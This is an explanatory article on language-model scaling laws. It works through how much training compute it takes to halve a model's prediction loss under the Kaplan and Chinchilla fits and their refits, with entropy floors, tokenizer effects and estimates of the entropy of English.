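# The compute cost of halving a language model's prediction error, and what that cost says about AI progress

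## What does a language model's loss measure, and what would it mean to halve it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, and training adjusts the program to improve those probabilities. By the best-known formula for how compute affects this process, from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), halving the prediction error takes about a million times more compute. Yet models improved greatly as developers scaled up their compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, who sets out this puzzle in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), grants that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a perceptible leap over the model before. How much these two facts conflict depends on what the error measures and which error is to be halved.

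### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text up using a fixed vocabulary; the one that Kaplan and colleagues used had 50,257 entries. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss (also called log-loss or cross-entropy) depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. For a text of n tokens it is

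L = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the true token at position i, having seen the tokens before it. Researchers normally compute it on text they have kept out of the training data. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, turns nats into bits.

Suppose a model gives the true tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The losses on those tokens are 0.693, 2.303 and 0.105 nats, which average to 1.034 nats, or 1.491 bits, per token. About three quarters of the total comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. The loss on a token would be zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and infinite if the model gave it a probability of 0. A practical upper end of the scale is about 10.8 nats (ln 50,257), the loss of a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over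 50,257 tokens.

Perplexity is another way to express the loss, calculated as e raised to the loss in nats. Here it is e^1.034 ≈ 2.81, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.81 equally likely tokens. Halving the loss reduces the perplexity to its square root, 1.68 in this example, rather than to half.

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. If a passage breaks off after "the coin came up", and "heads" and "tails" follow equally often, the best a model can do is give each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that gives "heads" 0.8 and "tails" 0.2 has a loss of 0.223 nats when the next word is "heads" and 1.609 when it is "tails", for an average of 0.916. Its average loss is 0.223 nats higher than the best possible because its probabilities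 are wrong.

The same split works for any text. Write P for the true probabilities of the possible next tokens and Q for the model's. Adding and subtracting one term gives

−Σ P ln Q = −Σ P ln P + Σ P ln (P/Q)

The left side is the expected loss. On the right, −Σ P ln P is the entropy of the text, and Σ P ln (P/Q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the entropy as the loss of the best possible predictor. This is called the entropy floor, or irreducible loss, and the KL divergence is the excess loss, or reducible loss. The floor depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor may use, because, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from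 the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, extra context never increases entropy.

"Halving the error" can thus mean halving the total loss or halving the excess. In the coin passage, no model could halve the total loss, because half of 0.916 is 0.458, which is below the floor of 0.693. A model could halve the excess by lowering its probability of "heads" from 0.8 to about 0.72.

With real text nobody can look up the true probabilities, so researchers have to infer the floor. They usually do it by fitting a curve with a constant term to the losses of many models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss as

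L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. They read the constant E as the entropy of natural text. That reading needs an assumption which the algebra above does not. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, spell it out: an infinitely large transformer (the standard type of network for language models), given unlimited data, would have to be able to match the true distribution exactly. If it could not, the fitted constant would sit somewhat above the true entropy, and a different kind of model might get below it.

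The formula of Kaplan and colleagues has no constant term to represent a floor on the loss. They knew that the entropy of language is above zero and that the curve must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data. Their millionfold figure therefore applies to the total loss. Adding a floor to the formula would change the figure by an amount that depends on uncertain estimates of that floor.

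### Training compute and power laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. A simple rule estimates it. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

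C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule ignores the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which is a small share of the total when the model is large relative to the length of text it processes at once. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models and calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

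A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and the choice affects the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute budget, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split between model size and training data that gives the lowest loss. A formula that gives loss as a function of compute alone normally assumes a split at or near the best one for each budget.

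Such formulas are usually power laws, in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to a fixed negative power:

L = A × C^−α

The number α is the scaling exponent. In a power law, multiplying compute by a given amount multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, regardless of the starting point. With α = 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss to 89 percent of its previous value, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 89 percent of that. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log C, so a power law is a straight line with slope −α on a chart where both axes are logarithmic.

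A straight line shows that the law holds over the range plotted, but not that the returns are good. If a tenfold step took up the same length on both axes, a line with slope −0.05 would drop less than three degrees from the horizontal. The lines in the published charts look much steeper. As Forethought's essay points out, the horizontal axes in Kaplan and colleagues' charts cover many factors of ten while the vertical axes cover about half of one, and the plots are clipped and stretched so that the line runs from corner to corner. A reader can work out the slope only from the numbers on the axes.

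Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) discusses a related chart, common in announcements of new models, that plots the share of test questions answered correctly on a linear axis against compute on a logarithmic one. A straight line on this chart means that each additional percentage point requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so the compute needed grows exponentially even though progress looks steady.

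### The cost of a halving

Let k be the factor by which compute must grow to halve the error. Under a power law the error shrinks by k^−α, so k^−α must equal 1/2, and

k = 2^(1/α)

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the same expression for the excess loss. It also applies to the total loss when there is no floor, as in the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. The expression doesn't depend on the constant A or the starting point, so the fifth halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor as the first. The same formula holds for data or model size, each with its own exponent.

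| Scaling exponent α | Increase needed to halve the error | Error left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 79% |
| 0.05 | 1,048,576 times | 89% |

Halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, so small changes in the exponent α matter a great deal when α is small. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.06 cuts this multiplier from about a million to about 100,000. An error of 0.01 in a fitted exponent can therefore change the estimate tenfold, so it is safer to treat any single estimate of the compute needed as an order of magnitude. Zhao and Ren stress that a fitted exponent describes only a particular family of models over the range the researchers measured.

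A floor raises the price of halving the total loss. If the floor is E and the present excess is x, halving the total means cutting the excess from x to (x − E)/2, and compute must grow by a factor of

[2x/(x − E)]^(1/α)

With no floor, halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. Suppose instead that the loss is 3 nats and the floor is 1. Halving the loss to 1.5 nats means cutting the excess over the floor from 2 to 0.5. That is two halvings of the excess, so the compute factor is squared, to 2^(2/α). If the excess is no larger than the floor, no amount of compute can halve the loss.

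### Comparing losses across texts and tokenizers

Losses from two papers can be compared only if they were measured on the same text. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) tested the largest version of GPT-3 separately on each of the 22 sources in *The Pile*, a collection of text. Its loss, in a unit explained below, was 0.53 on the background sections of patents and 2.02 on generated mathematics problems. The gap reflects both how unpredictable each kind of text is in itself and how unfamiliar it was to a model trained mostly on web pages and books, and a raw loss cannot separate the two. The rate at which loss falls as models grow seems to vary less between kinds of text than the loss itself. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text outside the training set, the losses were somewhat higher but fell with model size at nearly the same exponent.

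Tokenizers cause a different problem. Long tokens carry more information than short ones, so they are harder to predict, and a model that uses them will have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. The usual remedy is to spread the total loss over the bytes of the text, since the number of bytes (roughly, of characters in English) is the same whatever the tokenizer:

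bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats ÷ ln 2

In *SuperBPE*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 8 billion parameters on equal compute. One used a conventional tokenizer that averaged 4.46 bytes per token. The other used a tokenizer whose tokens could span several words and averaged 6.09 bytes. The models scored 0.7465 and 0.7482 bits per byte, practically a tie. Those figures convert to about 2.3 and 3.2 nats per token, and a reader who saw only the per-token losses would think the second model much worse.

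Bits per byte is now the usual measure for such comparisons, but it is not fully neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A neutral measure would score these models equally, since none has learned anything, but on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. This happens because a standard tokenizer builds its vocabulary from strings that occur often, so even a uniform guess over that vocabulary favours ordinary English. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that any measure that avoids this must lack some other desirable property, such as giving the same score to two models that make identical predictions.

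These problems affect the halving cost less than the loss itself. For a given text and tokenizer, converting from nats per token to bits per byte multiplies every loss by the same constant, so the exponent doesn't change. Kaplan and colleagues likewise expected a change of vocabulary to rescale the loss by an overall factor, so they gave the constants in their formulas no fundamental meaning. The compute estimate still depends on the tokenizer, because D in the rule C ≈ 6ND is a number of tokens, and the same text contains fewer tokens when each one is longer. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models and found that the best ratio of training text to parameters stays nearly constant across tokenizers when the text is measured in bytes, but changes with the tokenizer when it is measured in tokens.

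## How much compute does it take to halve the loss?

Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, halving the total loss takes about a million times more compute. Later laws include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and under these, halving the excess above the floor takes roughly 50 to 90 times more compute, or a few hundred times more in some fits. The later laws also imply that no amount of compute would halve the total loss of any model larger than a toy model. Much of the difference between the millionfold estimate and the smaller ones comes from whether the total loss or the excess is halved. The rest comes mainly from how the two groups counted parameters and how small their models were.

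### Kaplan and colleagues: a million times

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on about 20 million web documents, or 23 billion tokens, collected from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers the network can process, because excluding them gave cleaner trends. The group then fitted a separate power law for each resource, for the case where the other two don't limit performance.

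| Resource | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.050 | about 1,050,000 times |
| Parameters | 0.076 | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | about 1,500 times |

The compute figure is the largest because training compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. Under the split that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, a millionfold increase in compute is enough to train a model about 25,000 times larger on about 42 times as many tokens.

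The exponent of 0.050 includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. Most of the runs used the same batch size, and large batches waste compute while the loss is still high, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each loss would have needed with much smaller batches. Their uncorrected trend has an exponent of 0.057, which implies that halving the loss takes about 190,000 times as much compute. A third estimate, which they derived from the shape of the training curves, is 0.054, or about 380,000 times as much. They recommended the corrected trend for extrapolation, and the millionfold figure comes from that trend, but the compute estimates from this one set of experiments differ by more than a factor of five.

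Toby Ord's essay for Forethought reads the same result from the chart. The loss falls from 6 nats to 3 as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. On this definition, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as about the 11th power, and the number of parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of what is asked, but Ord points out that the powers they have in mind rarely exceed 3.

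The arithmetic is right, but the 6-nat end of the range is less well supported than the 3-nat end. Kaplan and colleagues found a lump in their data at about 10⁻⁵ petaflop-days, where the best models change from one layer to two, and they excluded the one-layer networks from the fit. The first two of Ord's six tenfold increases in compute fall below that point, where the fitted line is extrapolated from larger models.

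A second halving, from 3 nats to 1.5, would go past the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their compute law to fail. Their recommended split of compute between model size and training text adds too little text for the law to hold indefinitely. Under the compute law, 42 times more text is enough to halve the loss if the model grows too, but under the data law, that much text can lower the loss by only about 30 percent, however large the model. The two laws are consistent while data is not the bottleneck, but loss falls faster under the compute law, which must eventually predict a lower loss than the data allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (9 × 10²³ FLOP), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values were highly uncertain and could shift by a factor of ten either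 way.

In 2020 they described that point as still many orders of magnitude away. Two years later, Chinchilla's training run used about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, which was most of the way there. Extending the law to 1.5 nats gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of what Ord lists for GPT-4. So the millionfold figure describes roughly one halving, from 6 to 3 nats, and developers could not have kept halving the loss by using a million times more compute each time.

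### Chinchilla: about 90 times for the excess

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their fitted formula, with the constants as published, is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The two terms after the floor are penalties, one for having a finite model and one for training it on a finite amount of text. The formula gives loss in terms of parameters and tokens, so finding the cost in compute takes one more step, which is to choose the best split for each budget. Writing D as C/(6N) leaves the excess depending on N alone once the budget is set:

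L − E = A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger model shrinks the first term and, by leaving less compute for text, raises the second. The sum is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties keep a fixed ratio to each other, and both shrink at the same rate as the budget grows. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)),  D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)),  L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

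With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent for the excess loss is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154, so halving the excess takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.154)).

A quicker calculation gives the same number. Halving the model penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so halving both penalties takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 91, times as much compute.

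### The refits

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the formula implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla and had found a similar ratio by two other methods. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and the loss from the dot's colour. That gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. Fitting the same kind of formula, they got

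L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

One cause was that the published exponents were rounded. At typical dataset sizes, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent. The more serious cause was that the original fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best fit, as Hoffmann's group later confirmed. The refit brings the best ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter.

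The refit also reduces the compute needed to halve the excess loss. The exponent for the excess rises to 0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute, with 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as many tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for both the parameter and token exponents. The compute multiple is about 60 if both exponents are one standard error lower, and about 40 if both are one standard error higher.

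It was also unclear which parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues had used. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible readings of the paper. The resulting counts differ by up to 15 percent for some models, but the fitted constants barely change. The researchers then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number did not change the exponents. Adding a fixed number to every count, which is roughly what including or excluding embeddings does, moved α anywhere from 0.199 to 0.481. With β held at its refitted value, a halving would take about 220 times as much compute at the lowest α and 28 times as much at the highest. These extremes come from severe distortions, since the largest numbers added were nearly the size of the smallest model in the study, but they show that the exponent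 is sensitive to this kind of counting choice.

Other data give roughly similar figures. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reduces 323 training runs to 18 compute-optimal points and fits them closely with a floor of 1.52 and an exponent of 1/6, which implies that halving the loss above the floor takes 64 times as much compute. The exponent was chosen in advance from theory, so the close fit shows that 1/6 is compatible with the data, but not that other exponents would fit worse.

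Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found somewhat poorer returns to compute. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. Their fitted exponents for the excess loss are 0.121, 0.127 and 0.136, which imply that halving it takes about 310, 230 and 160 times as much compute. Each fit uses only five small models, but the fits predicted well. One predicted the loss of a model trained with 300 times more compute than all five together to within 0.7 percent.

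The main purpose of that study was to find out whether the exponent survives over-training, which means training a model on more text than is compute-optimal for its size. Developers do this routinely because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, for example, had about 290 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues varied the ratio M of tokens to parameters from 20 to 640 and found that the excess fell along parallel lines on logarithmic axes. The algebra explains why. If α and β are equal and M is fixed, parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, so

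L − E = (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η),  with η = α/2

Changing M changes the multiplier in front but not the exponent η. With the constants for RedPajama, one of the three text collections, moving from 20 tokens per parameter to 640 raises the excess by about 18 percent at equal compute, and making up the difference would take about 3.3 times as much compute. Each halving after that still takes about 160 times as much compute. The pattern broke down for models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter.

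| Source | Error halved | Exponent | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, corrected | total | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues, uncorrected | total | 0.057 | about 190,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | excess | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | excess | 0.178 | about 49 times |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | excess | 0.167 (set in advance) | 64 times |
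| Gadre and colleagues | excess | 0.121 to 0.136 | about 160 to 310 times |

All the floor-based fits in the table, except possibly the 2026 one, treat the excess as the sum of a penalty for size and a penalty for data, and that form may be slightly wrong. It implies that the benefit of more text is the same at every model size, but in *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that growing the model and its training text together helps more than the sum predicts. Their alternative raises the sum to a power k, which multiplies the compute exponent, αβ/(α+β), by k. They used each formula to predict the loss of models well beyond the range of the fit. The average error was 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla form and 0.7 percent for theirs on one set of runs, but 2.5 and 2.3 percent on a second set. On a loss of 2 nats, a 5 percent error is 0.1 nats, which can be most of the excess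 for a large model.

### A worked example at 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP to spend, a little more than Chinchilla took. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the best split is a model of about 96 billion parameters trained on 1.74 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The predicted loss is

L = 1.817 + 0.073 + 0.069 = 1.960 nats

The excess is 0.143 nats, about 7 percent of the total. Finite size and finite data account for nearly equal shares of it.

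To halve the excess, the developer needs about 49 times more compute, or 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough to train a model of about 700 billion parameters on 11.6 trillion tokens. This lowers the excess to 0.071 nats and the total by 3.6 percent, to 1.888. No amount of compute could halve the original total, because half would be 0.98 nats and the floor is 1.82. Even unlimited compute would lower the original total by only 7.3 percent.

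Once the total loss falls to twice the floor, here 3.63 nats, no amount of additional compute can halve it. Under the refitted law, the loss reaches that level at about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 6,000 times less than Ord's figure for GPT-2. The total loss of any model trained well with more compute than that can no longer be halved.

These numbers are extrapolations. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 300 times less than the 10²⁴ FLOP in the example. The excess at 10²⁴ FLOP also depends heavily on the fitted floor, which is uncertain. If the true floor were 0.05 nats lower and the total loss were unchanged, the excess would be about a third larger.

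The same formula shows what happens along the way. At any point, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes is the exponent for the excess multiplied by the share of the total that is excess:

slope = 0.178 × (L − E)/L

| Compute (FLOP) | Total loss (nats) | Excess (nats) | Slope of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.49 | 1.67 | 0.085 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.74 | 0.051 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 | 0.027 |
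| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute in the table cuts the excess loss to 44 percent of its previous value. The slope of the total loss shrinks as compute increases, because the floor makes up a growing share of the total.

### Why the two laws give such different exponents

Fitting a power law without a floor to a short stretch of this table would give an exponent that depends on where the stretch lies. Around 10²⁰ FLOP, the exponent would be close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a similar pattern in new training runs, with a steep exponent at small scale and a gentle one of 0.029 to 0.030 at larger scale, nearly the same for every training algorithm used. If a power law with an exponent of 0.03 continued to hold for the total loss, halving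 the loss would take about ten billion times more compute. But a floor would also make the slope flatten, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the floor out of a fit can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

But the floor can't be the whole explanation. According to the table, the total loss should fall more steeply at small scales, with a slope of 0.085 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and more below that, whereas Kaplan and colleagues saw a nearly straight line down to far smaller budgets. Ord's halving from 6 nats to 3 takes a million times more compute by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, but about 1,200 times more by the refitted Chinchilla formula. The two formulas roughly agree on the compute needed to reach 3 nats, at 8 × 10¹⁸ and 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, though this is partly luck because the texts and tokenizers differed. They disagree about 6 nats, which takes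 7 × 10¹² FLOP by the first formula and 6 × 10¹⁵ by the second. Nearly all of the gap is therefore in the compute needed for very small, very poor models, where the Chinchilla formula is far outside the range of its data.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces this part of the disagreement to the embeddings. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but in a small model they can outnumber the rest. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 10 million other parameters has about 10 million in its embeddings, and a model with a thousand others has nearly half a million. Kaplan and colleagues counted neither the embedding parameters nor the compute used on them, so they greatly understated the size and compute of their smallest models. This stretches the low end of the horizontal axis and flattens the line. In the limit of very small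 models, the omission has the same effect as dividing α by three, which cuts the compute exponent for the excess from 0.178 to about 0.088.

Pearce and Song tested the explanation by using the Chinchilla formula to simulate Kaplan and colleagues' study, with 20 models of 790 to 1.58 billion parameters and the embeddings left out of the counts. The exponent for how the best model size grows with compute was 0.74 to 0.78 in the simulation, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 paper and about 0.50 in the Chinchilla paper. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out. They roughly reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent for the loss, 0.057, by leaving out the embeddings, using small models and fitting a formula without a floor.

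This is good evidence that the two groups observed much the same behaviour and described it differently. It favours the Chinchilla description for present-day models, where embeddings hardly matter. The disagreement also mattered in practice, since developers who followed the 2020 advice built models that were too large for their training data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the two recommendations by assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct. Under Chinchilla's recommended split, the loss curve is then a perfect power law. Under the 2020 split, tokens grow only as the 0.27th power of compute, so the data penalty eventually dominates. With the refitted constants, each halving of the excess would eventually take about 1,100 times as much compute, rather than 49 times.

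### Does the Chinchilla law make the returns worse?

Ord's essay for Forethought argues that the Chinchilla paper makes the picture of scaling, if anything, worse. He cites a grey curve in one of the paper's charts that shows the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. The curve levels off on logarithmic axes, where a power law would be a straight line. Ord concludes that the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of accuracy, "meaning even worse scaling".

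That is correct for the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues mention a slight curvature in the relation between compute and loss, and the shrinking slopes in the table above show the same curvature. But a formula with a floor produces this curvature however fast the excess loss falls. Ord's accuracy measure, 1 divided by the loss, has a ceiling of 0.55 when the floor is 1.82, and the model in the worked example already scores 0.51. Ord's conclusion amounts to saying that the compute needed to approach the ceiling grows without limit, which would be true of any method of predicting text that is partly random.

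The Chinchilla law is a straight line again when we plot the excess loss instead of the total, and the line is steeper. Compute grows as about the 5.6th power of 1 divided by the excess, whereas Ord found a 20th power for the total. A 5.6th power is still well above the powers of 3 or less that computer scientists are used to. The difference between the two exponents doesn't show that returns improved between 2020 and 2022, because they describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues' data would also have given a steeper line if they had fitted a floor.

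The argument depends on the bend coming from a floor. A curve could also bend because large models were trained less well than small ones, or because the returns themselves were getting worse. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues present some evidence for the floor in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next token in encoded images and in records of chess games, then rescaled each training curve so that compute and loss both ended at 1. When they subtracted the fitted floor before rescaling, the curves for all the model sizes coincided. They tried subtracting other amounts in the image task, and the curves no longer coincided when the amount was far from the floor. They also prove that the curves can coincide in this way only if the best loss at each compute budget,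 after the subtraction, follows a power law. The models were small and weren't trained on ordinary text, so these results make the floor a credible explanation of the bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' curve but don't prove it.

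## How far can the loss fall, and does the floor rescue the poor returns?

If the loss has a floor, halving the part above it takes between 50 and 90 times as much compute, rather than about a million times. But nobody can observe the floor, and published estimates of it differ by about as much as a large model's entire loss above it. The computational scientists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argue that a floor makes the returns to scale look worse. They are right about the total loss, but most of that total comes from text that no model could predict, and the increase in compute needed to halve the rest stays the same.

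### Measuring the entropy of English

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the floor with a guessing game. He reduced English to 27 symbols (26 letters and a space) and took 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. A reader went through each passage letter by letter, guessing each one until they got it right. With about 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

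To get from guesses to entropy, Shannon imagined an identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could rebuild the passage from the number of guesses each letter took, so the list of numbers carries the same information as the text. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter lies between two bounds:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

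With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, and used rough calculations to argue that it also held for a human. He also warned that estimates over longer stretches of text would be more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

The sample was small. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Estimates from random subsets of 100 sessions mostly ranged from 1.12 to 1.47 bits per character and tended to be too low. The researchers' own estimate, extrapolated to unlimited context from the 1,000 best sessions, was 1.22 bits per character.

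Language models offer another way to estimate the entropy, because a model's loss can never be below it. In *Cross Entropy of Neural Language Models at Infinity*, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2018) trained a network with 46 million parameters on English news and reached 1.21 bits per character. They then fitted curves to the effects of training data and context length, and extrapolated both to infinity. This gave 1.12 bits per character, which they presented as an upper bound on the entropy.

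Larger models have since done much better. The 8-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues trained in 2025 scored about 0.75 bits per byte. They were tested on different text, which may explain part of the gap, but 1.12 bits looks more like the limit of one small network than a property of English. Any fitted floor is open to the same doubt because it is also an extrapolation.

### The floors in the scaling laws

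Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a chart and refitted it, which gave a floor of 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. The chart's colour scale stops at 2.00 nats, so both floors lie below any loss it could show. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cautions that a credible floor needs measurements over a long enough range of resources, and that a floor is more plausibly a property of the task if several well-chosen learning setups converge on it.

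Suppose a model has a loss of 1.96 nats, roughly what the refitted law predicts for 10²⁴ FLOP. Its excess is 0.27 nats if the floor is 1.69 and 0.14 if the floor is 1.82, so halving the excess means reaching a loss of 1.825 in the first case and 1.89 in the second. By the refitted law, reaching 1.89 takes about 49 times as much compute, while reaching 1.825 would take roughly ten million times as much, because it is barely above that law's floor of 1.82.

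The choice of floor also affects the exponent. If the refitted curve is correct, subtracting 1.69 from it instead of 1.82 leaves a slope of about 0.152 around 10²⁰ FLOP, so a halving seems to take 95 times as much compute. That is close to the 90 times that Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply, which suggests that much of the disagreement between the two fits comes from the floor. The same error has a larger effect around 10²⁴ FLOP, where the loss is closer to the floor. The slope there is 0.094, and a halving seems to take roughly 1,500 times as much compute.

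The floor is still uncertain in newer work. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web text from August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. At 4.5 bytes per token, that range is about 0.33 nats per token wide, more than twice the example model's excess loss.

The table puts the estimates in one unit. The conversions for the two scaling laws assume 4.5 bytes per token.

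| Source | Text | Method | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | a biography | one reader guessing letters | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Ren and colleagues | newspaper sentences | online guessing, extrapolated | 1.22 |
| Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii | news | small network, extrapolated | 1.12 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | mixed training text | fitted constant | about 0.54 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | mixed training text | refitted constant | about 0.58 |
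| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | web text, August 2026 | floor used in their fits | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

### Why there is no single floor

These numbers measure different quantities. Shannon's reader predicted text without punctuation from about 100 letters of context, while a modern model predicts every symbol on a web page and can use thousands of characters of context. The floor depends on the kind of text, the tokenizer and the amount of context.

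The floor depends heavily on the kind of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama-3.3-70B on 925 short stories from Reddit. That is far above the 1.96 nats in the example, even though the model is capable and has 70 billion parameters. The paper also reports lower entropy in children's stories than in general fiction, and higher entropy in poetry. Adding more fiction to a training mix would therefore raise the floor without making the model worse.

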